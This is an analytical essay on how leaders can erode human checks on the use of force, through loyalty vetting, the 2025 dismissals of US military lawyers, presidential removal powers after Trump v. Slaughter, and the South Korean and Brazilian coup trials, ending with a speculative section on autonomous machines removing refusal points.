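Nearly every vetting system uses words such as trust, judgment and allegiance, so the wording of a standard reveals little about whether it screens for reliability or personal loyalty. A better test is whether the right answers would change if someone else were in charge. If they would, the screen is measuring loyalty to a person. Gambling debts would worry an adjudicator under any president, but a question about insulting Kash Patel makes sense only while Patel runs the FBI. A candidate loyal to a procedure will follow the rules even if she dislikes the leader or the leader wants them broken.

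This test detects personal loyalty better than loyalty to a party or a nation. Abrams found that Soviet rocket forces chose recruits with "sound" political backgrounds, and that Russians, barely half of the population, held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. A new general secretary would not have changed either preference. Abrams warned that his information on other countries was fragmentary, but the preference for Russians looks much like the ethnic stacking that Arab rulers used.

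A commander who sees his crew daily will notice a drinking problem sooner than a distant board will. But if he also wants approvals, he should not decide whether an approver has become unreliable. The nuclear programme gives the chain of command both jobs, noticing problems and judging reliability. This matters less for missile crews, who were never meant to refuse an authentic order.

Written reasons help because someone can check them later. VanderMolen and Tilley won their cases because the Air Force had recorded why it wanted them out, and the record contained nothing except their doubts. Both cases would have been harder to win if the Air Force had written only "loss of confidence," and an agency that knows this will learn to write less.

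American vetting mostly lacks an appeal to an outsider. The reviewing official, the clearance panel and the records board all work for the department whose decision they review. Tilley's records board sided with him, but an assistant secretary reversed its decision. The courts that eventually helped did so six to eight years after the discharges. An approver removed during a crisis needs an answer within days, and a court can't reinstate her in time for her to refuse the strike.

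The case against outside review is that it would force agencies to keep some people they have good reason to distrust, because they often can't disclose the evidence. One mistake could expose an agent or leave a disturbed person near a warhead. A workable compromise might let the agency suspend an approver immediately while an outside adjudicator with a clearance examines the reasons. The decision she was about to make would have to wait or go to someone the agency had not chosen. Otherwise, a ruler could use the suspension to keep her out of that decision, even if she later won her appeal.

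### What screening out doubters does to everyone else

Removing a few doubters can do more harm than their number suggests. Suppose 90 out of 100 candidates would each refuse a particular unlawful order with probability 0.1, and the other ten, who think hard about such orders, would refuse with probability 0.9. The average is 0.18. If seven approvers are drawn from this pool and all must agree, they would block the order about 75% of the time. If an interview removes the ten doubters, the average falls to 0.1 and the seven would block it only about 52% of the time. This happens without the ruler bribing or threatening anyone, and the 90 who remain are as likely to refuse as before.

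A real interview screens out only the doubters who answer honestly. Those who hide their doubts get through and may still refuse later, so the loss is probably smaller than in the example. But the approvers who remain have learned not to raise objections early, when an objection might still change a plan. They have also all passed the same test, so they are more likely to share blind spots.

The historical evidence shows only that this kind of screening happened. The 49 missile officers were about 0.15% of the roughly 33,600 people who lost certification in about the same years. But most people in the programme never had a launch key, and the 49 include only officers who left the Air Force, not those it quietly moved to other duties. Some of the 10,000 removals for poor attitude may also have involved doubts, though many were surely cases of boredom or slack work. Nobody can say how much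 the screening lowered the refusal rate, because no crew has ever received a real order to launch.

An agency that wanted its approvers to be able to refuse could ask each candidate to describe an order they would not approve, and reject anyone who can't think of one. Candidates would soon learn to prepare an answer, so the agency would also need to look at what they had done when a superior was wrong.

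## What happens when a ruler can dismiss the approvers?

Vetting can keep doubters out of an approval loop, but some people start to object only after they have the job. A ruler who can dismiss approvers has less need to predict who will object. Dismissal also affects the remaining approvers, who see what their colleague lost and why. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers in February 2025 and explained on television that he did not want roadblocks, which is the best-documented recent American case.

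### What a judge advocate does before a strike

The US armed forces call their uniformed lawyers *judge advocates*, or JAGs. In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236 of them and the Navy about 1,030, according to Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026). Much of their work is on courts-martial, discharges and soldiers' wills. Those who work on operations help write the rules of engagement, review orders before a commander issues them and advise whether a target is lawful. One told the researcher Craig Jones that he had given legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone, a figure quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*

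Judge advocates only advise, but approvers rely on their advice. Advice that a target is unlawful gives a commander a reason to refuse and something to show his superiors, while advice that it is lawful gives him some protection from blame if the strike goes wrong.

A Judge Advocate General heads the lawyers in each service and advises its secretary and its chief. The services recruit, train and equip forces, but regional commands with their own legal staffs run most strikes, so the Judge Advocates General have no regular role in an ordinary strike. However, under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the services assign judge advocates on the Judge Advocate General's recommendation, so a new one can influence who is advising a commander a year or two later.

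### What the statutes protect

Congress has tried to protect military lawyers' advice by statute. No officer or employee of the Defense Department may interfere with the Army Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the Army's leaders, or with the ability of judge advocates in military units to give such advice to their commanders. The Air Force and Navy have equivalent provisions. A letter from 13 senators, released by Senator Hirono's office (2025), quoted the statute and called the dismissals a direct violation of it.

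That claim is probably too strong. The statute protects the giving of advice and doesn't mention dismissal. It restrains officers and employees of the department, and the president, who appoints each Judge Advocate General with the Senate's consent, is not clearly one of them. A former Navy personnel lawyer makes a more careful argument in Just Security's *How the Pentagon Personnel Firings Threaten Our Apolitical Military*. He accepts that officers serve at the president's discretion, but thinks that removing lawyers because they are seen as roadblocks is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the law. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

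The statute also lets commanders ignore the advice or operate without a lawyer present. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, notes that no law requires judge advocates at tactical and operational headquarters. A determined defense secretary could remove them with an administrative directive.

### Two dismissals and a vacancy

On the evening of February 21, 2025, Trump and Hegseth announced the removal of Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, the Army's Judge Advocate General, and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, his Air Force counterpart. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the chief of naval operations and the Air Force's vice chief of staff lost their posts the same night. The Navy's Judge Advocate General had resigned late in 2024, and the admiral doing his job stayed on, according to Military.com's *'People Are Very Scared'*, though many accounts count three dismissed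 lawyers.

Two days later Hegseth told Fox News he wanted lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice and don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks". The next day he told reporters he meant "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also said he wanted the best possible recommendations on lawful orders. He did not name an order that either general had obstructed or might obstruct.

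Hegseth also justified changing the posts by suggesting that military lawyers had been choosing their own leaders. Richard Harding, who held the Air Force post from 2010 to 2014, replied that a promotion board makes the selection and that more than 90 percent of its members are not lawyers. Hegseth also planned to cut the posts from three stars to two because he thought the military had too many generals. Congress had raised them to three stars after the Bush administration kept senior military lawyers out of its discussions on interrogation, and later made the third star optional. Harding expected two-star lawyers to miss meetings where their advice was needed. In March 2026, Hegseth signed a memo that lets the services recommend a three-star officer again.

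Hegseth chose Christopher Eason, a former Oklahoma National Guardsman, as the Air Force's top judge advocate. Every previous holder of the post had come up as an active-duty judge advocate, according to Savage (2026), in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*. Eason withdrew all the advisory opinions his predecessors had issued in reply to questions from the field, effective September 1, 2026. The Air Force said that many cited superseded rules and that lawyers could still use them as "persuasive analytical authority". In an internal message, it gave lawyers a stricter instruction not to "cite, rely upon, or apply" the opinions as precedent, including in advice to commanders.

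This is weak evidence about strikes, because the opinions dealt with matters such as promotions, discharges and requests for records, and lawyers had never treated them as binding on later cases. Savage, who reports for The New York Times, did not think the change merited a general news story yet.

### A review without a published result

On March 11, 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to review their legal offices. *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), gave them 45 days to report and six months to make changes. It recommended that judge advocates keep military justice and operational law, including the law of armed conflict, and that civilian general counsels take contracts, real estate and most environmental law. Every recommendation had to preserve the independence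 of the Judge Advocates General.

Hegseth's stated aim was to free military lawyers from civilian work so that they could advise commanders. He said in a video that legal offices had grown "bloated" and "duplicative", according to *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), an article from the Pentagon's news service. An unnamed insider told Defense One that the real aim was probably to shift legal decisions to the general counsels, who are political appointees and may be more responsive to civilian leaders. The memo gives little support for that claim on strikes, because it leaves operational law with the uniformed lawyers.

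Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former judge advocate, agreed with Hegseth that some military lawyers were doing civilian work, and hoped the department would place them closer to commanders. Meanwhile, the administration had been moving many of them away from commanders. It approved temporarily assigning more than 600 judge advocates as immigration judges, and lent dozens more to the Justice Department as prosecutors. An adviser who is hearing immigration cases in another city can't object to a strike, so reassignment can remove her from the approval process without a dismissal.

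The 45 days ran out in April. In June, Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* reported that the department had published no results, and none seem to have appeared since. The six months for making changes ended in September.

By then Hegseth had announced another, open-ended review. The department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, oversees it and its panel reports to Hegseth, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) reproduces the headline of a November 4 department news story, so at least one review was apparently still to come.

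The department already had an outside panel for studying military justice. Its 13 members, chosen by officials from all three branches of government, served eight-year terms set by statute. In March 2025 the department ordered the panel to stop work and reassigned most of its staff. By the end of April it had told the members, without explanation, that their service was over. The panel reviewed the military's criminal code and had no role in strikes, but its closure shows that a fixed term gives members little protection if the department can close their office and reassign its staff.

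### Holsey and Widmar

Admiral Alvin Holsey led US Southern Command, which runs the strikes on boats that the administration accuses of carrying drugs. He retired in late 2025 with two years left in his term, ProPublica's Raquel Rutledge wrote in 2026. He gave no reason in his retirement announcement. The New York Times reported in October 2025, citing unnamed officials, that he had raised concerns about the strikes. Critics infer that he left because of the strikes, or that Hegseth pushed him out. Holsey does not appear to have publicly confirmed either account.

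Brigadier General Eric Widmar was the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a post usually much closer to current operations than that of a service's top lawyer. In 2026 he decided to retire nearly a year early. He told Rutledge that the job had forced him to live apart from his wife for two years and he wanted to put his family first. General Dan Caine, the chairman, praised his advice and said he would miss it.

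Military experts told Rutledge that the departure worried them because it fit a pattern of senior officers leaving with little explanation. But Widmar did explain his decision, and two years of separation after 28 years of service is reason enough to retire. Nothing public contradicts him, so his departure should not count as evidence of pressure. His retirement does open the post to a new appointee, as any retirement would.

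The wider pattern has several causes. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* lists at least 20 senior people who have left under Hegseth. Before he took office, he had attacked officers for supporting diversity programmes, and he removed some people over suspected leaks. Few of these departures have a known link to legal advice or a refused order.

### The case for a power to dismiss

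Hegseth's defenders appeal to civilian control, arguing that an elected president can't direct the armed forces if he can't replace the people who carry out his decisions. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who was very popular, for openly opposing his strategy in Korea. Few people now think Truman shouldn't have had that power. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, criticised the 2025 removals but accepts that an administration may choose leaders who will carry out its policies, as long as the policies are legal.

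Some critics also object to the advice itself. In 2015 David French, a former Army lawyer, wrote that the rules of the time had shifted combat decisions from experienced soldiers to far less experienced lawyers. Charles Pede, then the Army's Judge Advocate General, warned in 2021 that two decades of counterterrorism had accustomed commanders and lawyers to rules much stricter than the law of war requires. A lawyer who presents those stricter rules as law can block a lawful strike.

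Independence does not guarantee good conduct either. Tim Parlatore, a lawyer who has represented both Hegseth and Trump, cited James Crawford, a former Judge Advocate General of the Navy. In 2018 a military appeals court found that Crawford had unlawfully influenced a rape case. A president who could not remove such an officer would have to leave him in charge of other cases.

These arguments justify a power to remove lawyers and would support using it on one who gave bad advice. They are much weaker support for removing two at once without identifying any bad advice. French himself later wrote that dismissing judge advocates leaves the rules unchanged and may make the advice worse.

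### What dismissal teaches those who remain

If seven approvers must all agree to a strike, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful one, they block it 79% of the time. If the ruler replaces one of them with a loyalist who always approves, the chance of a block falls only to 74%. But if the dismissal also frightens the other six, so that each is half as likely to refuse, the chance falls to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), and most of the drop comes from the six who remain.

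The 13 senators made this argument about the lawyers, warning that judge advocates would conclude their posts depended on loyalty. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, worried more about commanders, who might stop following legal advice for fear of the consequences. That would weaken the lawyers even if their advice stayed the same.

Fear of being fired does not necessarily make people more willing to say yes. In *'People Are Very Scared'*, a serving Air Force lawyer wondered whether following the Trump administration's guidance would get people fired by the next administration. A lawyer who expects to outlast the president may write down every doubt to protect herself later. Dismissals probably most affect the advice of people who need the current administration's approval soon, such as a colonel hoping to become a general.

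### Why lawyers in the field were never a bulwark

Some observers had hoped that the thousands of judge advocates below the top level would stop unlawful orders even if their leaders could not. Maurer, a retired Army judge advocate, calls this too optimistic, for reasons that have little to do with Hegseth. He asks what would happen if the general commanding the 82nd Airborne Division were ordered to run armed patrols with local police and suspected that the order was illegal.

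Her senior lawyer would owe his professional duties to the Defense Department, not to her, so she could not confidentially discuss with him whether to disobey. If he advised her to disobey a lawful order, he might be helping her commit a crime. Military defence lawyers could not advise her until the authorities had started formal action against her. The lawyers who help soldiers with personal matters handle wills, family law and minor disputes.

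The division's lawyer could call the lawyer at the next headquarters up, who could call the one above, until the question reached the legal adviser of whoever had issued the order. That adviser might agree that the order was unlawful and recommend withdrawing it. But if he had already reviewed it and the lawyers broadly agreed that it was lawful, the division's lawyer would go back and reassure the general. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, and she would have a defence for disobeying only if this one was patently unlawful.

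If the general had thought of the patrols herself, her lawyers would have reviewed the order before she issued it and could have told her to drop it. A military lawyer can therefore do the most to prevent an unlawful act by advising the person who gives the order. A commander gets this advice when she decides on a strike, but the drone crew that receives her order largely doesn't. When the order comes from the president or the defense secretary, the lawyers best placed to prevent an unlawful act are a handful in Washington.

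Maurer concedes that a lawyer in this position would probably ignore the risks and advise the general anyway. But the formal route depends on the top lawyers being willing to tell the person who issued the order that it is unlawful. Dismissing them therefore matters more, even though lawyers in the field could never have done that job.

### Can Congress protect an approver's job?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether US counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, respect privacy and civil liberties. It can demand documents and publish findings but cannot stop a programme. Its five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. On January 27, 2025, Trump dismissed all three Democrats, leaving the board with one Republican and no quorum.

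The statute creating the board has no provision on dismissing members. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, arguing that the board could not be independent if the president could fire its members at will. The government argued that the president could fire them because Congress had not forbidden it. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two members in May 2025. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order, which kept them off the board while the appeal continued.

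Congress had barred presidents from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without claiming any of these. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, a trial judge ordered the government to reinstate her and the appeals court let the order stand, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case.

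On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission are unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld those limits. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove subordinates who exercise his power, because otherwise they don't answer to him and he can't answer to voters for what they do. The three liberal justices dissented. In a commentary in the conservative Daily Signal, also titled *Trump v. Slaughter*, Smith (2026) stresses that any president can use this power, including a future Democrat.

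Roberts left some offices outside the rule. He acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Under the same opinion, Congress may also set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her own case continues. That ruling was narrow. The Court found that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

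The decision's reasoning applies at least as strongly to military force, because deciding whether to fire a missile is a clearer use of executive power than regulating mergers. A law that gave a strike approver a fixed term and barred the president from removing her would therefore probably be unconstitutional. Congress would be on safer legal ground creating its own body to review strikes afterwards, but that body could not block them. Congress may also be able to bar commanders and the defense secretary from dismissing an approver on their own authority. The president could still dismiss her, but he would have to do it himself and answer for it.

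A board that only investigates and reports, like the privacy board, has a better claim to be exempt because it makes no decisions for the president. But it also advises him and sits within the executive branch, which weakens that claim. Under *Slaughter*, overseers with more power to stop a president are likely to have weaker protection against dismissal.

### What would show that dismissals changed approvals?

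The most useful evidence would be a record of strikes that commanders proposed and then dropped. A researcher would compare requests from before and after February 2025, matched by target type and the rules in force, and count how often lawyers objected and how often commanders followed their advice. Changes in the legal opinions would also be informative, especially if lawyers had begun to approve targets they used to reject on similar facts. The Navy might offer a partial comparison, because its top lawyer left before the dismissals. But Navy lawyers also saw the news of the dismissals, so the comparison would probably understate any effect.

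No public record of this kind exists. The strike counts can't substitute for one, because looser approval rules and White House demand could each help explain the rise in strikes in Somalia in 2025.

The most direct evidence available comes from the boat strikes. In November 2025 NBC News reported, citing six unnamed sources, that the senior judge advocate at Southern Command had objected to the strikes in August, before they began, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. If the report is right, a senior lawyer was still willing to object six months after the dismissals, and his objection failed because he had no veto.

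Other officers have also gone against the administration's wishes. Hegseth wanted transgender troops out of the armed forces, and boards of ordinary service members received instructions that all but required them to vote for removal. Navy and Marine Corps boards still kept the member in nine of 12 cases, according to a news account reposted in Drudge Retort's *Hegseth Barred Trans Troops*. Twelve cases are few, and voting to keep a colleague is much easier than refusing a strike the president wants, but the votes suggest that the dismissals had not frightened everyone into compliance.

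A provision that Senator Elizabeth Warren added to the Senate's 2027 defence bill would order the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, to study the Pentagon's lending of judge advocates (military lawyers) to the Justice Department. *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (2026), from Warren's office, describes an audit that would cover morale and readiness but not the advice that commanders receive about strikes.

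## What happened when presidents asked their own appointees to back an unlawful use of force?

Courts rarely learn how officers respond when a president asks for something unlawful, because presidents who succeed seldom face trial. Two presidents who failed were tried. In South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to stop parliament from voting it down. Most of the officials he had picked obeyed him, but his plan stalled among the officers and soldiers below them. In Brazil, the Supreme Court found that Jair Bolsonaro had tried to stay in power by force after losing the 2022 election. He had appointed all three of his service chiefs, but two refused to back him, and the troops never received an order.

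### The people Yoon had chosen

Yoon made Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general who had been a year ahead of him at Choongam High School in Seoul, head of the presidential guards and then, in September 2024, defence minister. Yeo In-hyung, who ran the Defense Counterintelligence Command, had gone to the same school, and so had the interior minister. Opposition politicians warned that this group might be preparing martial law. Kim replied at his confirmation hearing that the public would never accept it, that he doubted the army would obey and that he would not follow such an order himself, but three months later he was running the martial law operation.

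School ties don't explain everyone's obedience. Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command and Kwak Jong-keun of the Army Special Warfare Command had not attended Choongam. They got their posts in the same round of promotions as Yeo, in November 2023, and Yoon dined with all three in the months before the declaration.

### A cabinet meeting with nothing to decide

South Korea's constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate on martial law, and the prime minister and relevant ministers to countersign it. The president doesn't have to follow the cabinet's view, but a missing signature should have been an obstacle.

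The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that he had briefly explained his purpose to Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and nine ministers just before going on television. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, he gave them no details and no chance to express an opinion, so the court did not accept that they had deliberated. Yoon went ahead without the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers.

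Several participants, including Han, testified that Yoon had told them his decision without asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The finance and foreign ministers have said they objected. The Seoul High Court found that Yoon had also violated the rights of nine other cabinet members, whom he called too late or not at all. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for this and related offences, including falsifying the proclamation afterwards to hide the lapse. Han and Kim had both signed the false version, days late.

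In a separate perjury case, the High Court concluded that Yoon had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). The two rulings are compatible because Yoon could have wanted enough ministers present for a quorum without wanting their advice.

Attending did not protect the ministers. Han is serving 15 years and Kim was sentenced to 30, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). When an appeals court shortened the justice minister's 25-year sentence in October 2026, it still presumed that, given his career, he had known the decree was unconstitutional.

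### What the commanders were willing to do

The National Assembly can end martial law with the votes of 151 of its 300 members, so Yoon had to keep members out of the chamber or remove them before they voted. The Constitutional Court found that he called the national police chief six times and ordered the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside". The police chief sealed the building.

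On September 21, 2026, a Seoul court convicted five commanders. The table draws on a Korean report of the verdict, 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*.

| Commander | What the court found | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | Planned with Yoon and Kim beforehand and wrote a memo that included 14 arrests | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence | Sent troops to the Assembly and passed on an order to drag members out, but told his men to go unarmed | 15 years |
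| Moon Sang-ho, defence intelligence | Sent men to the election commission to detain staff and seize its servers | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief and martial law commander | Banned political activity and asked the police to block the Assembly, but forbade special forces to use tasers or blanks | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special warfare | Took the leading part in sending troops into the Assembly to stop the vote | 9 years |

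None of the five refused to send troops, but Lee and Park limited the weapons, which may have prevented deaths. According to the indictment, as reported in CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*, Yoon had told Lee troops could shoot if they needed to.

At least one Yoon appointee refused to help. Hong Jang-won, first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon phoned him and told him to help Yeo's command. Yeo then asked him to find the people on the arrest list. Hong says he decided the request was insane and did nothing. His refusal alone couldn't end the search, because Yeo also asked the police chief, who says he ignored the request too.

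### Where the order stalled

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the capital defence command's operations chief, caused the first delay while doing a routine job. Aircraft needed the command's permission to enter the no-fly zone over central Seoul, and he told parliament that he held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. This delayed them by about 40 minutes, until army headquarters approved the flight without him, an example of alternative approval. Meanwhile, the police let members of parliament into the grounds for about half an hour before sealing the gates again, and some who arrived later climbed the fence.

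Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led capital defence troops at the Assembly, told the Constitutional Court that Lee had ordered him to go in and bring members out. He asked Lee to reconsider and told a second unit not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified that he received a similar order and did not pass it on. Unlike Xu Qinxian in 1989, neither man told his superiors to find someone else, so nobody replaced them that night.

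But officers other than Yoon's handpicked commanders also complied. Kim Hyung-ki's order came from his brigade commander, Lee Sang-hyun, who received a 10-year sentence. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who held the same rank as Cho, received 12 years after his special forces group broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026).

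Inside the building, parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors while soldiers moved slowly and avoided fights. At about 1 a.m., two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. If soldiers had removed 40 of those members, the vote would have failed. The troops withdrew soon after, and the cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

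The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to "citizens' resistance and the passive performance of duties by military and police forces". The judges who sentenced Lee Jin-woo likewise cited the crowd and the passivity of field commanders and soldiers as reasons nobody used direct force. But some of the soldiers' passivity may have been confusion, because many had not been told what the mission was. No one can say how many would have dragged a member out if an officer beside them had insisted.

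A month later Yoon's guards faced a similar choice. On January 3, 2025, the Presidential Security Service used barricades to stop investigators from arresting him, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. When the investigators came back on January 15, some of the service's leaders still wanted to resist, but most of the guards stood aside.

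In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His lawyers argue that his martial law declaration was a lawful warning to an opposition that was abusing its majority. The appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

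### Three service chiefs and a draft decree

Bolsonaro had replaced Brazil's military leadership well before he needed its help. In March 2021 he dismissed his defence minister, and all three service chiefs left the next day. He then appointed Admiral Almir Garnier to command the navy and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior to command the air force. A year later he put General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes in charge of the army.

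Bolsonaro lost the election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on October 30, 2022. Freire Gomes told the police that on December 7 Bolsonaro presented a draft decree and said it was still under study. A week later the chiefs saw a new version. It declared a state of defence, a constitutional emergency that restricts some rights, and created a commission to examine the election, according to Brazil Reports. Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's aide, testified that the president had read and edited the draft, removing the orders to arrest other officials but keeping the one for Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who ran the election authority, as Correio Braziliense (2025) reported.

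Freire Gomes and Baptista say they told Bolsonaro in person that they opposed the plan. Baptista told the police he had said he would take no part, according to Congresso em Foco. He also said he had told the president that nobody had found fraud in the voting machines.

Baptista says Freire Gomes warned Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. In the Supreme Court in May 2025, Freire Gomes denied having declared Bolsonaro under arrest, and Moraes rebuked him for departing from his police statement (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Both men could be telling the truth, because warning Bolsonaro about an arrest is different from declaring him under arrest.

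The third chief, Garnier, gave a different answer. Freire Gomes recalled that Garnier had put himself at Bolsonaro's disposal, while Baptista said Garnier had offered his troops, according to Jornal do Tocantins. Garnier denied offering troops and said he had seen only points on a screen, not a draft decree.

In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, Garnier and six others by four votes to one. Bolsonaro received just over 27 years in prison, and Garnier, the only service chief convicted, received 24. The panel found that an armed criminal organisation had attempted a coup and the violent abolition of democratic rule. It also convicted them over the damage rioters did to public property and protected buildings in Brasília on January 8, 2023.

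The dissenter, Luiz Fux, thought the court lacked jurisdiction and that the evidence against Bolsonaro was insufficient. Moraes led the case although he was an alleged target of the plot, which is a fair reason for unease about the judgment. Bolsonaro says he only discussed constitutional options. *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the justices are voting until December 15, 2026, on a law that could shorten the sentences.

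The refusals came from top commanders the president had chosen. Nobody knows what colonels and conscripts would have done, because no order reached them. No rule let the army chief block the plan, but in practice he could, because his service was by far the largest and the navy could hardly have held the country alone. The plotters understood this. In messages the police recovered, Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, called Freire Gomes a coward and urged an ally to attack Baptista and praise Garnier.

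They may also have looked for a way around him. Prosecutors alleged that the general in charge of land operations had agreed to move troops if Bolsonaro signed, but the court acquitted the general for lack of evidence.

### Why one set of appointees refused

Brazil is the clearest evidence here that appointment does not make an officer a loyalist. The same president appointed Freire Gomes and Garnier, yet they gave opposite answers, which shows why counting who appointed whom is a poor way to predict behaviour.

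Several differences between the two cases could explain the results:

- **Timing:** Bolsonaro sought support for a decree he had not signed, and Freire Gomes had a week between meetings to think. Most of the orders in Seoul came by telephone at night, after the president had announced martial law on television, which made them look official.
- **Company:** Freire Gomes and Baptista heard each other object. The Korean commanders took separate calls, and each could assume that the others were obeying.
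- **The president's future:** Bolsonaro's term ended on December 31, so unless the plot worked he could punish a refusal for only about two weeks. Yoon had more than two years left.
- **Selection:** Yoon had known Kim Yong-hyun since school. Brazilian presidents choose service chiefs from a small group of top-ranked officers who have spent decades rising through their own institution.

The timing explanation is weakest for Yeo, who had discussed the plan with Yoon repeatedly and still took part. Otherwise, the cases don't separate these causes. The trials also can't show how often appointees refuse, because both presidents failed. When appointees agree and the plan works, witnesses usually stay silent and the judges may have been replaced.

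Much of the evidence also comes from people with something to gain. Freire Gomes and Baptista had kept quiet about the meetings until the police investigated, and having refused was their best defence. Cid had a plea agreement and received a two-year sentence. The special counsel law entitled Kwak to a lighter sentence for cooperating. Kim Yong-hyun claimed that Kwak had misheard the crucial order, and that it was to bring out agents (*yowon*), not lawmakers (*uiwon*).

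Hong reports in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and did not accept Kim's version. But two of its eight justices wrote that future impeachment trials should apply the hearsay rule more strictly. The best-supported facts are those that several witnesses with different interests describe, such as the order to empty the chamber, and those that cameras recorded, such as the soldiers' slow advance.

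### If machines had gone to the National Assembly

What follows is inference, because no army has machines that can enter a crowded building and carry people out. Suppose Yoon had had such machines, and Lee and Kwak could each have sent them with a single command.

If machines had replaced the soldiers, Cho and Kim Hyung-ki would have received no order to delay, and there would have been no soldiers to hang back. Only Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun, the commanders and perhaps a few operators would have remained in the chain. If either commander's machines could have cleared the chamber, stopping them would have required both commanders to refuse. In reality both sent their troops, but if each had had the illustrative 20% chance of refusing used earlier, and they had decided independently, both would have refused 4% of the time.

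The commanders might have behaved differently with machines, though. An officer who passes on a bad order to soldiers can hope they will carry it out badly. Lee told his men to go unarmed, and he might have hesitated to send machines that would do exactly what he said. But he would not have had to worry about disobedience, as Egypt's generals did in 2011.

The crowd would probably have mattered less against machines. Staff and protesters slowed the soldiers largely because the soldiers didn't want to hurt them. Machines would need a rule against hurting people in their software, and whoever controlled the software could change it. Machines kept ready near the Assembly might also have arrived before most of the members did.

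The same government's drone operation provides some evidence. In October 2024 the military flew drones over North Korea. On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court found that Yoon and his allies had meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. It reduced Yoon's sentence in that case to 23 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons North Korea had sent south.

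No one stopped the drone flights by refusing to take part. The flights were secret, needed few people and had a plausible military purpose, so the crews may never have suspected there was anything to refuse. The operation in Seoul needed hundreds of soldiers, who could see on arrival that they were facing elected politicians and fellow citizens. Operators in a distant control room would see only what the cameras and their commanders showed them.

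Kim Moon-sang might still have had a say, because a drone also needs permission to enter closed airspace. He couldn't see the Assembly and knew less than Cho did, but his approval was required and he could ask what the flight was for. If software granted that permission automatically, he would lose the chance to ask too.

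## Does a single appointer for every approver make approval automatic?

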